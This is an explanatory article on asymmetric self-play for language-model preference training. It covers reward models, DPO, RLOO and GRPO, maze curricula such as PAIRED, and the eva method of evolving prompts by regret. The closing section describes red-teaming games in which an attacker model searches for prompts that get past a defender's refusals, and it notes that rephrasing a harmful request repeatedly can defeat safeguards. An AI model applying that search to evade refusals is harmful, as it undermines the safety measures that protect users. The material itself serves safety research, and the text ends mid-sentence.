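# Asymmetric self-play in preference training: one model writes the prompts, another learns to answer them

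## Preference training and the idea of a second player that writes the prompts

Asymmetric self-play is a way of training a language model in which one player, the generator, writes prompts and another, the responder, learns to answer them. The players can be two separate models or one model in two roles. Once the responder handles one kind of prompt well, the generator moves on to another. The idea comes from research on simulated agents in mazes and simple games. In 2024 two papers brought it to preference training, the stage at which a language model learns which answers people like better. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, by Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, has the generator look for prompts on which the responder could do better. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, by Zheng, Guo and colleagues, has it look for prompts on which the responder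 fails.

Ordinary preference training has only one learner. Its prompts come from a prepared collection that stays the same as the model improves.

### How preference training works

A language model reads a prompt *x* and produces an answer *y* one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in *y* gives π(*y*|*x*), the probability of the whole answer. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's parameters, θ. By the time preference training starts, the model has already learned to continue ordinary text and imitate example answers.

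Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe from there. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that this second model scores highly. The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

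$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points raises the chance to about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as likely as possible (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Some systems replace the reward model with a safety classifier or a language model instructed to grade the answers. Here, "judge" refers to all three.

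With a judge in hand, the training problem is:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\underbrace{x \sim \mathcal{D}}_{\text{fixed prompts}}}\Big[\, \bar{r}_\theta(x) \;-\; \beta\, K_\theta(x) \Big]$$

Training draws a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, has the model answer it, and adjusts the model to increase the average reward of its answers, $\bar{r}_\theta(x)$, minus a KL penalty, $\beta K_\theta(x)$. The quantity $K_\theta(x)$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained to maximize reward without this penalty ends up giving answers that score well but read badly.

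β sets the strength of the restraint. For a given reward model, the problem has an exact solution, in which the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one scores a point higher, the ideal model is about 7 times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

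Asymmetric self-play replaces the term under the brace, the fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$, with a generator $\pi_\phi(x)$, so the prompts can be optimised alongside the answers. Lambert points out that in most reinforcement learning an agent's action affects the situation it faces next, whereas in preference training a model's answer to one prompt normally doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A generator that adapts to the responder restores some of that dependence.

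The generator also needs its own goal. If it shared the responder's goal, it would write the easiest prompts, since those bring the highest rewards. Later methods differ mainly in the goal they give the generator.

### Two families of update

The objective does not fix how to change the model's parameters. The methods in this field mostly use one of two approaches.

Online reinforcement learning works from fresh answers. The responder writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the update makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so. "Good" needs a point of comparison, and two popular algorithms take it from the other answers in the same group. One is RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends for language models. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the rest. For a group of *G* answers with rewards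 $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

GRPO, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers succeeds with reward 1 and the other three fail with reward 0, RLOO gives the successful answer an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1/3. GRPO gives them about 1.73 and −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

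The other approach is DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the ideal model makes it than the reference model does. When two answers to the same prompt go into the Bradley–Terry formula, the prompt-only term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the two models' probabilities:

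$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Lowering this loss widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. The preference pairs used for training can come from people, other models, or the responder itself. Ye and colleagues, for instance, sample several answers per prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Lambert reads the comparisons so far as showing that DPO does slightly worse than online methods, and says teams keep using it because it is much simpler to run.

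### Why fixed prompts run out of use

Both families learn from differences between answers to the same prompt. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every RLOO advantage is zero, and so is the numerator of every GRPO advantage. The judge's scores then don't affect the update, and only the KL penalty still changes the model. In DPO on freshly sampled answers, the best and worst answers are tied, so they don't form a real preference pair.

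It makes no difference whether the shared reward is high or low. A prompt that the responder always answers well gives a flat group, and so does one that it always gets wrong. Suppose the reward is simply pass or fail and each answer passes independently with probability *p*. Then a group of *G* answers is flat with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight:

| Chance that one answer passes | Chance that the whole group is flat |
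|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 50% | under 1% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

A fixed prompt set therefore becomes less useful as training succeeds. Prompts in the middle of the range move toward the top, where they provide little training signal. Some prompts from the bottom move up to replace them, but the supply is finite. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe many later models followed, used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert.

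A reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same reward, so the training signal becomes noisy before it disappears. Four polished answers might score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. RLOO turns that difference into a tiny update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which produces the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the model may learn from noise in the reward model's scores. Lambert describes this bias toward low-variance prompts and a variant of GRPO that removes the division. The variant also gives less weight to hard prompts where only one answer out of many succeeds, though these can be very informative. Zheng and colleagues raise the more general concern that performance can level off on a static prompt set because the reward model no longer distinguishes between the answers.

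The arithmetic doesn't show how quickly a real prompt set becomes less useful for training, which depends on the model, the judge and the prompts. It also doesn't show whether a generator is the best remedy.

### Alice, Bob and the maze designer

The name "asymmetric self-play" and the basic scheme come from Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. They gave one simulated agent two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice acts first, moving about and perhaps opening a door or switching off a light, then hands control to Bob. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, if the environment can be reset, repeat it. Alice sets each task by doing it herself, so she can't set an impossible one, at least when actions are reversible or the environment can be reset.

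Their rewards use only time. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, then

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where γ is a scaling constant. Bob wants to be quick. Alice wants Bob to be slow but pays for her own steps, and an episode has a maximum length, so that a failure by Bob counts as using up all the remaining time. Say the limit is 80 steps. If Alice sets a 10-step task and Bob fails, Bob's time is 70 and Alice earns 60γ. If she sets a 30-step task and Bob fails, his time is 50 and she earns only 20γ. A 10-step task that Bob finishes in 12 earns her 2γ. Alice's best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, and when Bob learns it she has to find another.

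In a toy corridor of 25 positions, Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared this Alice with one that moved at random. The random Alice helped Bob at the very beginning but held him back later, because she almost never wandered far enough to set a long trip. The trained Alice kept lengthening the trips. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that in small deterministic environments, once neither player can improve alone, Bob must be able to take the fastest route between any two states. Held and colleagues, who were working on a related scheme at the time, thought the game was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this conclusion depended on a sudden jump in Bob's behaviour, which they considered unlikely in practice.

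Three years later, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that the task-setter perform the task. Its designer builds a whole maze, placing the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall on a grid. Without that requirement, tasks can again be impossible, and the designer's objective has to account for this.

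### Three rules for choosing tasks

Dennis and colleagues compare three rules, each of which corresponds to an old principle for making decisions under ignorance. The designer can choose tasks at random (Laplace's principle of insufficient reason). It can choose the task on which the learner earns the least (Wald's maximin rule). Or it can choose the task with the largest regret, meaning the gap between the best achievable reward and the learner's reward (Savage's minimax regret). The following rewards are invented for illustration:

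| Maze | Learner's reward | Best possible reward | Regret | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | random, 1 time in 4 |
| A few walls | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | random, 1 time in 4; **largest regret** |
| Long labyrinth | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | random, 1 time in 4 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | random, 1 time in 4; **hardest for the learner** |

The random rule wastes some training on mazes the learner has mastered or can never finish. The "hardest" rule is worse, because impossible mazes give the lowest reward, so the designer builds those and the learner gets nothing from them. A designer that maximizes regret avoids impossible mazes because the best possible reward there is also zero, which makes the regret zero. In preference training, the equivalent of an impossible maze is a prompt that no answer can satisfy, such as a request for the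 contents of a letter that nobody has opened.

The "hardest" rule has a second weakness when the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt, so the comparison data do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. A prompt can look hard merely because the reward model scores every reply to it low. Regret subtracts two rewards for the same prompt, which cancels any shift common to all its replies. A safety classifier that outputs the probability that an answer is safe has a more natural common scale across prompts, which matters in attacker and defender games because the attacker often follows the "hardest" rule.

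Regret is hard to calculate because the best possible reward is unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret by adding a third player. The designer builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try it several times. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward. The designer and the antagonist are trained to maximize this difference, and the protagonist is trained to minimize it. In an impossible maze, both agents get zero reward, so the designer does too. Because agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the designer scores highest with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, which is much the same target as Alice's.

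After training, Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed, with 50 attempts per maze for each method:

| Training rule | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Hardest for the learner | 10% | 0% |
| Largest regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

The differences were small on simpler layouts. The "hardest" rule failed in a second experiment, in which the opponent could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the opponent's permitted strength had reached its maximum, the opponent that minimised reward drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while the PAIRED opponent left the task solvable.

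The theory behind PAIRED is more conditional than these results. The protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible if the three players reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing strategy alone, and the designer and antagonist are jointly playing their best response to the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may never reach such a state. They also prove that a learner with minimal worst-case regret succeeds at every solvable task, provided that some single strategy can do so and that a wide gap separates success from failure. Mazes have that gap, but reward-model scores are continuous, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

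The estimate's accuracy also depends on the antagonist's skill. If the antagonist stops improving, a solvable maze that it fails to solve looks the same as an impossible one. Language-model versions have the same problem in another form, because Ye and colleagues compare several answers from the responder itself instead of using a separate antagonist.

### Symmetric self-play keeps the prompts fixed

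In preference training, "self-play" often means symmetric self-play, in which both players write answers. They receive the same prompt, a judge decides which answer is better, and the model learns to beat its opponent, often a copy or an earlier version of itself. Ye and colleagues point out that work of this kind still relies on a fixed prompt distribution. In the objective above, symmetric self-play changes how the model learns from $y$ but does not change $x \sim \mathcal{D}$.

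In SPIN, a related method that Zeng and colleagues describe, the two players have different jobs but the prompts are still given. One player writes answers that should resemble those in a set of expert demonstrations, and the other tries to tell the two apart. A choice of formula lets one set of parameters serve both players, and each round becomes a single update much like DPO, with the expert's answer as the preferred one and the model's own earlier answer as the rejected one. SPIN never trains on a prompt from outside the demonstration set, however many rounds it runs, so it still has the limitation that Alice and Bob's form of self-play was meant to remove.

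### Rewriting prompts with a language model

A prompt generator has to produce sensible text, whereas a maze designer only has to place blocks on a grid. Most random strings of words don't make sense as prompts, so many methods start from a seed prompt and have a language model rewrite it.

The best-known recipe is Evol-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues published in 2023 to make training data for the earlier, imitation stage. A language model receives a seed prompt and an instruction on how to change it. The model writes a more demanding version of the same task if the instruction is "in-depth", or a new task if it is "in-breadth". Each result can become the seed for another round. Self-Instruct, an older recipe, also starts from seeds but produces its variations independently of one another.

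In an example from Ye and colleagues, the seed prompt is a request for the C# code of a distributed transaction manager, with pseudocode first and interfaces next. One rewrite adds a requirement to check the code against unit tests. A later one changes the topic to a Java system that manages small services in the cloud, including load balancing and fault tolerance. The rewrites get more demanding, but much of the change is heavier wording. One opens with a request for "a suite of syntax", which is hardly clearer than the original "code".

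This kind of rewriting is easy to steer, since changing the instruction changes the prompts. Ye and colleagues name two drawbacks. The rewriting model receives no information about how the responder did on the seed, so it may add difficulty in the wrong place. It also works from one seed at a time, which limits variety. Evol-Instruct also doesn't specify which seeds to rewrite, and earlier users mostly treated them all alike, which amounts to choosing at random. Choosing seeds by the responder's rewards makes the prompts adaptive, even if the rewriting model never learns.

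## First view: write prompts on which the model could do better than it does

Ye and colleagues call their method eva, for "Evolving via Asymmetric Self-Play". It uses the responder's rewards to choose seed prompts, which a language model then rewrites. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a later, revised account with clearer definitions. In both versions, the generator's objective is high regret, as it is for the maze designer in PAIRED.

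The argument for regret starts from the developer's goal of a model that does well on whatever people will ask it. If the developer knew the mix of future prompts, the generator could imitate it. Otherwise, the developer needs another way to choose training prompts. Regret is a good candidate, as it was in the mazes, because it is high for prompts that have a better answer than the responder is giving.

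### The two-level objective

Ye and colleagues write the problem as one optimization inside another:

$$\phi^\star \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{R}\big(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\text{true}};\, \mathcal{D},\, \theta^\star(\phi)\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^\star(\phi) \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\bar r_\theta(x) - \beta K_\theta(x)\Big]$$

The second line is ordinary preference training, except that the prompts come from the generator $\pi_\phi$. The first line ranks generators by how well the responder does after training on their prompts. $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the mix of prompts the responder will face in use, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of seeds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move knowing that the other will then make its best reply.

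The function $\mathcal{R}$ is a placeholder for the generator's goal. Since $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is unknown, Ye and colleagues fill the placeholder with regret:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi_\phi, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]}_{\text{ideal responder}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]}_{\text{actual responder}} \,\Big]$$

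The 2024 version of the paper reverses the two terms. Taken literally, that formula would make the generator favor prompts on which the responder has nothing left to learn. The error didn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm uses the absolute value. In the 2025 version, Ye and colleagues corrected the formula and redefined *r* to include the KL penalty, so the ideal responder is now the best one that stays reasonably close to the reference model.

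With regret as the goal, the two models play a zero-sum game in which the generator tries to raise regret and the responder tries to lower it. The ideal reward on a given prompt doesn't depend on what the responder does, so for the responder, lowering regret is the same as raising reward. Any standard preference-training algorithm can therefore train the responder.

### Estimating regret from a few answers

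As with mazes, nobody knows the ideal reward, and *TRACED* (2025), a paper on curricula for simulated agents, gives this as the reason for using proxies. Where PAIRED used a second agent, eva takes the best of several answers from the responder itself. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the score of the prompt is

$$\text{offline:}\;\; \max_i r_i - \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{online:}\;\; \max_i r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$$

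"Offline" here means the responder answers a whole set of prompts before its next round of training, and "online" means it writes new answers at every training step. Ye and colleagues chose each formula because it gave the best results in its setting.

Best minus average is closer to the definition of regret, which compares the ideal answer with what the responder usually produces. Best minus worst is useful in offline training because the best and worst answers become the DPO preference pair, so the score measures how much the two answers in the pair differ in reward. When that gap is wide, the reward model is also more likely to have ranked them correctly.

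Ye and colleagues connect the gap to DPO more formally. For the ideal model, the reward gap between two answers equals the quantity that DPO increases. They conjecture from this that prompts with large gaps make training faster and help the model generalize. But the equality holds only for the ideal model, so it doesn't establish how a partly trained model will learn.

They also expect the estimate to improve during training, as the responder's best answers approach the ideal. That is true if the responder is heading toward the ideal. But a responder that has settled into one mediocre way of answering also produces a small gap, so we can't tell from the score whether it has done this or mastered the prompt.

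### From scores to new prompts

Training a generator by gradient ascent on regret can be unstable, so eva uses a simpler method to approximate the maximization. It scores the existing prompts, samples some in proportion to their scores, and rewrites those. Ye and colleagues compare this to a method for mazes that edits tasks with high estimated regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) explains why editing is preferable. Random search through a large space of tasks seldom finds one at the edge of the learner's abilities, and it succeeds less often as the learner improves.

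One offline round starts with 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection written mostly by people, and goes as follows:

1. The responder writes six answers to each prompt. A reward model grades them, and eva computes the gap between the best and the worst.
2. It samples a quarter of the prompts, 2,500, with probability proportional to the gap.
3. A language model rewrites each sampled prompt four times with the Evol-Instruct recipe, which produces 10,000 new prompts.
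4. The next training set is 80% new prompts and 20% old ones, both drawn uniformly at random.
5. The responder writes six answers to each prompt in this set and trains on the best and worst of each six.

Step 2 of eva scores only the seed prompts. Their rewrites go into training unscored, on the assumption that a rewrite of a learnable prompt is also learnable. An extra constraint could make a learnable prompt impossible, and the responder would still train on it. By contrast, the maze method, as Ye and colleagues describe it, tests every edited task and keeps only those with high regret.

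Offline scores also go out of date, because the responder changes while it trains. The online version therefore works in batches of eight prompts and keeps a buffer of rewrites. It has three phases:

- **Warm-up.** The batches come from the original set. After each step, eva takes the four prompts with the highest scores, writes four new versions of each, and puts the 16 rewrites in the buffer. This continues until the buffer holds 3,200 prompts. At 16 per step that should take 200 steps, although Ye and colleagues give the figure as 400.
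- **Mix-up.** Half of each batch now comes from the buffer, in proportion to score, and half comes at random from the original set. Rewriting continues as before. Used prompts and the oldest ones leave the buffer, which keeps its size constant.
- **Bootstrap.** When the original set runs out, all eight prompts come from the buffer. The top four receive two rewrites each, so eight new prompts replace the eight just used.

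From the bootstrap phase on, the responder never sees an original prompt again, and many of its training prompts are rewrites of rewrites.

The default generator does not learn in either version. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its parameters fixed, rewrites the seeds, and only the choice of seeds adapts. The responder is a separate and far smaller model, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B-it, although the plain-language summary of *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives the impression that one part of the model proposes problems and another part solves them. Ye and colleagues leave a trainable generator to future work.

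The results can therefore show whether it helps to choose seeds by estimated regret and have a strong model rewrite them, but not whether a generator can learn to write high-regret prompts. The method needs no extra prompts from people, but it relies on Gemini's ability to write clear and demanding ones. Gemini doesn't write the answers in the training pairs, so the responder isn't simply learning to copy a stronger model's replies.

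### A worked example

Suppose the responder answers three prompts four times each. The rewards here are invented.

| Prompt | Rewards | Best − worst | Chance of selection | Best − average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: name the capital of France | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.06 | 12% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Learnable: explain leap years to a child in under 100 words | 0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.25 | 83% |
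| Hopeless: report the contents of a letter nobody has opened | 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.02 | 7% |

Each chance is the prompt's score divided by its column total. For the learnable prompt under the offline formula, that is 0.40 / (0.06 + 0.40 + 0.04) = 80%. The easy and hopeless prompts both score low, for opposite reasons, and neither formula has to distinguish the two reasons. A rule that favoured low rewards would have ranked the letter first.

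The 0.80 answer shows that a good answer to the leap-year prompt exists, at least by the judge's score, much as Alice showed that a task was possible by doing it herself. It also gives the responder an example to learn from.

A fourth prompt could be "Suggest a name for a cat." If the four sampled suggestions are equally good, the true regret is zero. But the reward model's scores might vary with irrelevant differences in wording, giving 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70. The gap would then be 0.20, so this prompt would receive 29% of the draws under the offline formula, and the learnable prompt's share would fall from 80% to 57%. The responder would train to prefer the 0.70 suggestion to the 0.50 one and so learn the reward model's errors.

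If a prompt's answers are all equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the expected gap between the best and worst of six rewards is about 2.5*s*. With *s* = 0.1 that is 0.25, more than half the learnable prompt's gap. The expected gap from noise alone grows with the number of answers, from about 2.1*s* for four to 3.5*s* for sixteen, although a larger sample is also more likely to include a really good answer. Best minus average has the same weakness, but the expected gap is half as large, about 1.3*s* for six answers.

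So the gap identifies learnable prompts only if real differences in quality are large compared with the reward model's errors. Whether they are has to be measured, and the answer may vary by topic.

### Comparing the signals

Ye and colleagues tested several ways of scoring seeds while keeping the rest of the offline procedure the same. They first trained Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO on 10,000 ordinary prompts, then ran one round of eva. Their main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the win rate. MT-Bench, a smaller test with follow-up questions, rates answers out of 10.

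| Seeds sampled in proportion to | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst reward | 60.1% | 8.90 |
| Best minus average | 60.0% | 8.85 |
| Best minus second best | 60.0% | 8.86 |
| Average reward (favours high rewards) | 58.5% | 8.76 |
| Inverse of average reward (favours low rewards) | 56.7% | 8.79 |
| Variance of the rewards | 54.8% | 8.66 |
| Inverse of best minus worst | 52.3% | 8.64 |
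| *Before the eva round* | *51.6%* | *8.66* |

The clearest contrast in the table is between favouring prompts with wide gaps, which added 8.5 points to the win rate, and favouring prompts with narrow gaps, which added less than one. This is good evidence that the gap is useful for choosing which prompts to train on. Ye and colleagues interpret the poor result for narrow gaps as a sign that such prompts are often unlearnable or irrelevant, which fits the worked example.

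The smaller differences are less certain. A win rate of about 60% on 500 prompts has a sampling error of roughly two points, and Ye and colleagues report using a single random seed, so the 1.6-point advantage of choosing seed prompts by gap rather than by average reward could be chance. Choosing seed prompts uniformly still gave 57.5%, so much of the improvement comes from the rewriting itself. How the prompts are rewritten matters about as much as the signal used to choose them. With seed prompts still chosen by gap, the win rate was 60.6% with a recipe for increasing complexity, 58.7% with one for improving quality, and 57.2% with Self-Instruct.

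Variance came second to last in the experiment, which is odd because variance and the gap both measure how spread out the rewards are. For six rewards with a gap of *R*, the variance must lie between *R*²/12 and *R*²/4, so a prompt with three times the gap of another always has at least three times its variance. In the worked example with the cat prompt, variance would even do better than the gap, giving the learnable prompt 79% of the draws instead of 57%. Ye and colleagues also report only a weak correlation between variance and the gap. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic unless most prompts had gaps of similar size.

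They explain the difference by noting that two prompts can have the same variance but different ranges, and that the range better indicates how far the responder could improve. Another possible explanation is that variance squares the differences, so sampling in proportion to it concentrates the draws on fewer seeds, which would make the rewrites less varied. Another comparison gives some support for this. Always taking the prompts with the largest gaps gave 59.5% on Arena-Hard and 8.72 on MT-Bench, slightly worse than sampling in proportion to the gap.

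The question matters beyond this one table because research on simulated agents supports using the variance of rewards, the signal that did poorly for eva. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) recommends scoring pass/fail tasks by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's success rate, and calls this score learnability. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a pass/fail result, the paper suggests the variance of rewards as the natural counterpart for tasks with continuous rewards.

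### The shift toward maths and coding

Over three offline rounds, the prompts moved toward maths and coding. Ye and colleagues take this as a curriculum that nobody designed. Regret could explain the shift, because answers to maths and coding prompts are often clearly right or wrong, so a responder that sometimes succeeds will have a wide spread of rewards. The original UltraFeedback prompts show a related pattern, in which the topic with the lowest average reward also had the largest gap.

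However, the rewriter could account for part of the shift. Its instructions are to add constraints and reasoning steps, which makes prompts more technical whatever the seeds are. A Gemini model's ratings of prompt complexity rose from 2.90 to 3.84 out of 5 in the first round, then only to 3.92 and 3.98. This pattern suggests that most of the increase came from one pass through the rewriter, and less from tracking the responder's progress.

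It is also unclear how much maths the responder learned. Its MT-Bench ratings for maths, coding and reasoning went up. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, its accuracy fell from 24.6% to 24.3% after a round of eva with DPO and rose from 24.8% to 25.4% with SPPO, another preference-training algorithm. More maths prompts did not reliably lead to more correct answers here, perhaps because the reward model scores how good an answer seems without checking the result.

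### The worst-case guarantee

Ye and colleagues say that the responder in their game follows a minimax regret policy at a Nash equilibrium, which is a worst-case guarantee like PAIRED's. Their formal statement is more qualified, since it assumes "mild" technical conditions and covers local equilibria, in which neither player can gain by a small change in strategy.

This would apply to a trained model only if the generator found the prompts with the most regret among all possible prompts, using true regret and a reward function that is always right. The two players would also have to reach equilibrium. But eva takes its rewards from a reward model, estimates regret from a few samples, and searches only the prompts that a rewriter produces from 10,000 seeds. Training stops after a few rounds. Ye and colleagues accept that these approximations may keep the players from reaching an exact equilibrium,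 and rely on their benchmark results instead.

A result from the maze literature is closer to eva's actual procedure because it concerns choosing from a pool of scored tasks. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* cites a proof that a learner trained only on tasks chosen by regret follows a minimax regret strategy at equilibrium. eva doesn't meet this condition either, since a fifth of its offline prompts are drawn at random from the old set and the rest are unscored rewrites.

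The guarantee is also less informative for language models than for maze agents. A maze agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so no single strategy may be best in every maze, and minimax regret is one way to choose between imperfect strategies. A language model sees the whole prompt, so with unlimited capacity it could learn the best answer to each prompt separately and have no regret on any of them. Any training set that covered all prompts would eventually get it there. In practice, the choice of prompts matters because models have limited capacity and training ends early, and the equilibrium result does not cover early stopping.

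The approximation of regret costs something as well, and pass/fail rewards show how much. Suppose a prompt has a correct answer, and the responder finds it with probability *p*. The ideal reward is 1, so true regret is 1 − *p*. With six sampled answers, the expected scores are:

| Responder's success rate | True regret | Best − worst | Best − average | Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
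| 1% | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Best minus average estimates regret almost exactly once the responder succeeds at least half the time, but both proxies fail on the hardest prompts, where regret is greatest. If the responder succeeds once in a hundred tries, six answers will usually all be wrong, and the prompt will look the same as an impossible one. A worst-case guarantee is meant to cover these prompts. PAIRED's second agent could in principle find an answer that the first one misses, whereas eva uses only the responder's own attempts.

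This limitation may help learning. Six wrong answers give the responder nothing to imitate, so a prompt with a 1% success rate is a poor use of training time even though its regret is very high. The proxies behave more like learnability than like regret, and Ye and colleagues describe the gap as a measure of "learning potential". On this reading, eva's signal is good because it favors prompts the responder can learn from, not because of minimax regret theory.

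Experiments by Rutherford and colleagues support this reading. They trained simulated robots to navigate around obstacles and checked whether the usual regret estimates in that field picked out useful tasks. One of the two standard estimates didn't correlate with learnability, and the other correlated only weakly. The robot had already mastered many of the chosen tasks. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause was that the robot's predictions of its future reward, which both estimates use, were too inaccurate. eva's score doesn't use such predictions, so it doesn't have this problem.

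They also tried true regret, calculated from the success rate on tasks known to be solvable, and it did about as well as learnability. When they put unsolvable tasks back, the same formula did badly because it gave those tasks the highest scores. Regret is therefore a sound target for a generator that knows which tasks have solutions, but nobody has a list of which prompts do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites these findings as the reason it chooses tasks by learnability.

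Training can stall even when regret is known exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the learner has reduced its regret to the best achievable bound, the generator offers only tasks on which regret can't fall further. The learner then no longer sees other tasks on which it might still improve. A small language model could have the same problem with prompts that require knowledge it has no capacity to store. The sampled gap gives some protection, because prompts the model always fails get a low score. It gives less protection with open-ended requests such as poems, where random variation between answers may keep the gap wide however long the responder trains.

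The benchmarks in the eva papers report averages, so they can't show whether the responder's worst cases improved. Rutherford and colleagues designed a test that measures worst cases. They draw 10,000 random solvable tasks, find the small percentage on which a trained agent does worst, and run the agent on those again. In the single-robot experiment, all the training methods had similar average success on the full set, but their results on the worst cases differed considerably. Arena-Hard's win rate could hide the same kind of difference.

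## Second view: search for prompts on which the model fails

A person who wants harmful help from a language model can reword the request after each refusal. If the model refuses 999 out of 1,000 phrasings of a dangerous request, anyone who finds the remaining one still gets the answer. Average performance is therefore a poor measure of safety, and several research groups have concluded that the generator should look for the prompts on which the responder does worst. Their papers call the generator the attacker and the responder the defender. The game is zero-sum, as in eva, but the players compete over the responder's reward instead of its regret.

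OpenAI has reported that it trained an attacker called GPT-Red through self-play and then used it in training GPT-5.6, according to La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Reflections and Fragments*.

In the maze experiments, the "hardest" rule failed because the designer built mazes that nobody could finish. This is less of a problem in safety training, because a refusal is a safe reply to any harmful request. If the judge is a classifier that scores every refusal close to 1, the best possible reward is about 1 on every prompt, and regret is about 1 minus the responder's reward. The prompt with the lowest reward then also has the highest regret, so the two views lead to the same choice of prompts. The choices differ again once the judge also scores helpfulness, because some requests have no helpful answer.

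### GPO, the 2024 version of the game

Zheng and colleagues call their method GPO, for game-theoretical preference optimization. Its objective is

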